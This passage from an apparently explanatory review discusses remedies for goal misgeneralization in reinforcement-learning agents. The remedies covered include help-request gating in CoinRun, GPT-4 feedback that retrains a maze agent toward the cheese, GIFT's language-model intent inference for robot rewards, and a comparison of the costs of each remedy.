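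The researchers first decided when the agent should ask for help using five measures of its uncertainty about its action, such as a low probability for its top choice. All five raised its success rate, even when it asked very rarely, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent usually asked too late, most often at the far right wall after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin earlier in the level. One would expect this if the agent was confident that it should keep running right.

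Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which measures how much an observation differs from those seen in training. They applied it to the raw images and to the features in the agent's second-to-last layer. Both versions outperformed the uncertainty measures, and the version using features did so by more. However, asking the expert for help at random moments worked about as well as the anomaly detector and much better than the uncertainty measures. This was probably because the random requests came throughout the level, so the expert could often guide the agent before it passed the coin.

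To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers directly in the test levels to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. The controller that received the images called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's internal features called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second controller seemed to ignore the coin and call the expert near ledges, where the coin often lay.

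The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin at all. If so, no method that relies on that state can detect a misplaced coin. The evidence is indirect, because the second controller may have ignored a faint signal of the coin when ledges were an easier guide. Langosco and colleagues' agents touched visible coins more often than invisible ones, so at least some CoinRun agents respond to the coin a little. Both controllers far outperformed the other methods.

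*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found, in a small pilot, that uncertainty was a poor signal for when to ask for help. An agent with a limited budget could ask a language model for advice, but the agent's uncertainty did not indicate quickly enough that the goal had moved. The evidence is weak because the agent had used nearly all its budget by then and made only 1.0 to 1.6 requests on average after the move.

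Trinh and colleagues reported success at each frequency of help requests but did not penalize the agent for asking. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for coordinating with experts, includes such a penalty. It also lets the agent take back control after the expert has helped.

### Describing the goal in words

An instruction such as "get the coin" helps only if the agent already connects the words with the right object. If the agent receives the instruction only in levels with the coin at the end, running to the end fits the instruction equally well. The robot policy that often followed the camera angle instead of the command had the same problem. Dorn et al. (*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*) studied agents in an environment where instructions could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choices were often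 hard to explain.

Pretraining gives language models knowledge of words from outside the task. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used this knowledge in the maze game where the cheese lies near the top right corner during training. After two thirds of the training, they gave GPT-4 Turbo the mouse's intended goal, reaching the cheese, and some of the agent's routes. In 80% of queries, the output noted that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

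The researchers then recorded the agent in mazes with randomly placed cheese, asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of routes, and trained a reward model on GPT-4's answers. Finally, they returned the agent to the original mazes and trained it on that reward model instead of the original reward. They assumed that the new mazes had no reward; otherwise, as they point out, training there directly would have been simpler.

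They repeated this for ten sizes of the region that contained the cheese in training. The method improved test reward for seven sizes and made no difference for three. It helped most at size 4 and did not help at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. At large sizes, the ordinary agent already generalized fairly well.

GPT-4 judged correctly in 77% of cases whether a route reached the cheese (guessing would give 50%), but it solved only 10% of mazes itself. So a language model may be able to supervise a task that it cannot perform well, although its errors also enter the reward model.

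Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, put the language model between a new scene and a learned reward. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush. The language model compares the demonstration with ordinary movements in the same scene and infers an intent $\omega$, such as "pack art supplies". In a new scene, it replaces each relevant object with its equivalent from training and marks the others as distractors. If $f_\omega(\xi')$ is the translated version of a new trajectory $\xi'$, its reward is

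$$\tilde R(\xi'\mid\omega)=R\big(f_\omega(\xi')\big).$$

The learned reward $R$ stays the same. For this intent, modelling clay counts as a paintbrush. A method based on visual similarity might choose a dish scrubber instead, and one based on verbal similarity might choose a toothbrush. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT ranked pairs of trajectories better than both kinds of method. It also worked on a real robot arm.

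However, "set aside painting supplies" fits the same demonstration and would exclude the clay. The language model has to use common sense to choose between the two intents, and its choice may not match what this person wanted. Unlike with an ordinary reward network, the person can read the inferred intent and correct it before the robot acts.

### What the remedies cost

The experiments used different tasks, so their success rates do not show which remedy is best. Their costs also fall at different times:

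| Remedy | Computing or data | What people must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 40 to 60 minutes per run on one A100 processor | A level generator and a correct reward |
| Regret-based design | 80 to 110 minutes per run on the same processor | The same, though distinguishing levels can be rarer |
| ACE | 50 unlabelled levels and 100,000 extra training steps | One choice between two images |
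| Asking for help | An expert available while the agent is in use | An answer to every request |
| GPT-4 feedback in the maze | 158 recorded routes and 3,600 comparisons | A description of the goal and the maze |

Regret-based design takes about twice as long as randomization because the agent must also play levels just to estimate its regret. Where a simulator already exists, this extra time is small compared with the benefit of using levels too rare for randomization. Building an accurate simulator with a correct reward may take far more effort than the extra training, especially for a physical robot.

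GPT-4 made the 3,600 comparisons by judging 1,800 pairs of routes in both orders, because it tended to choose whichever route came second. Help requests are the only requirement in the table that continues for as long as the agent is in use. Developers could reduce the number of requests by training the agent on the supervisor's answers, but an agent that asks only after passing the coin would provide few examples of the decision it needs to learn.
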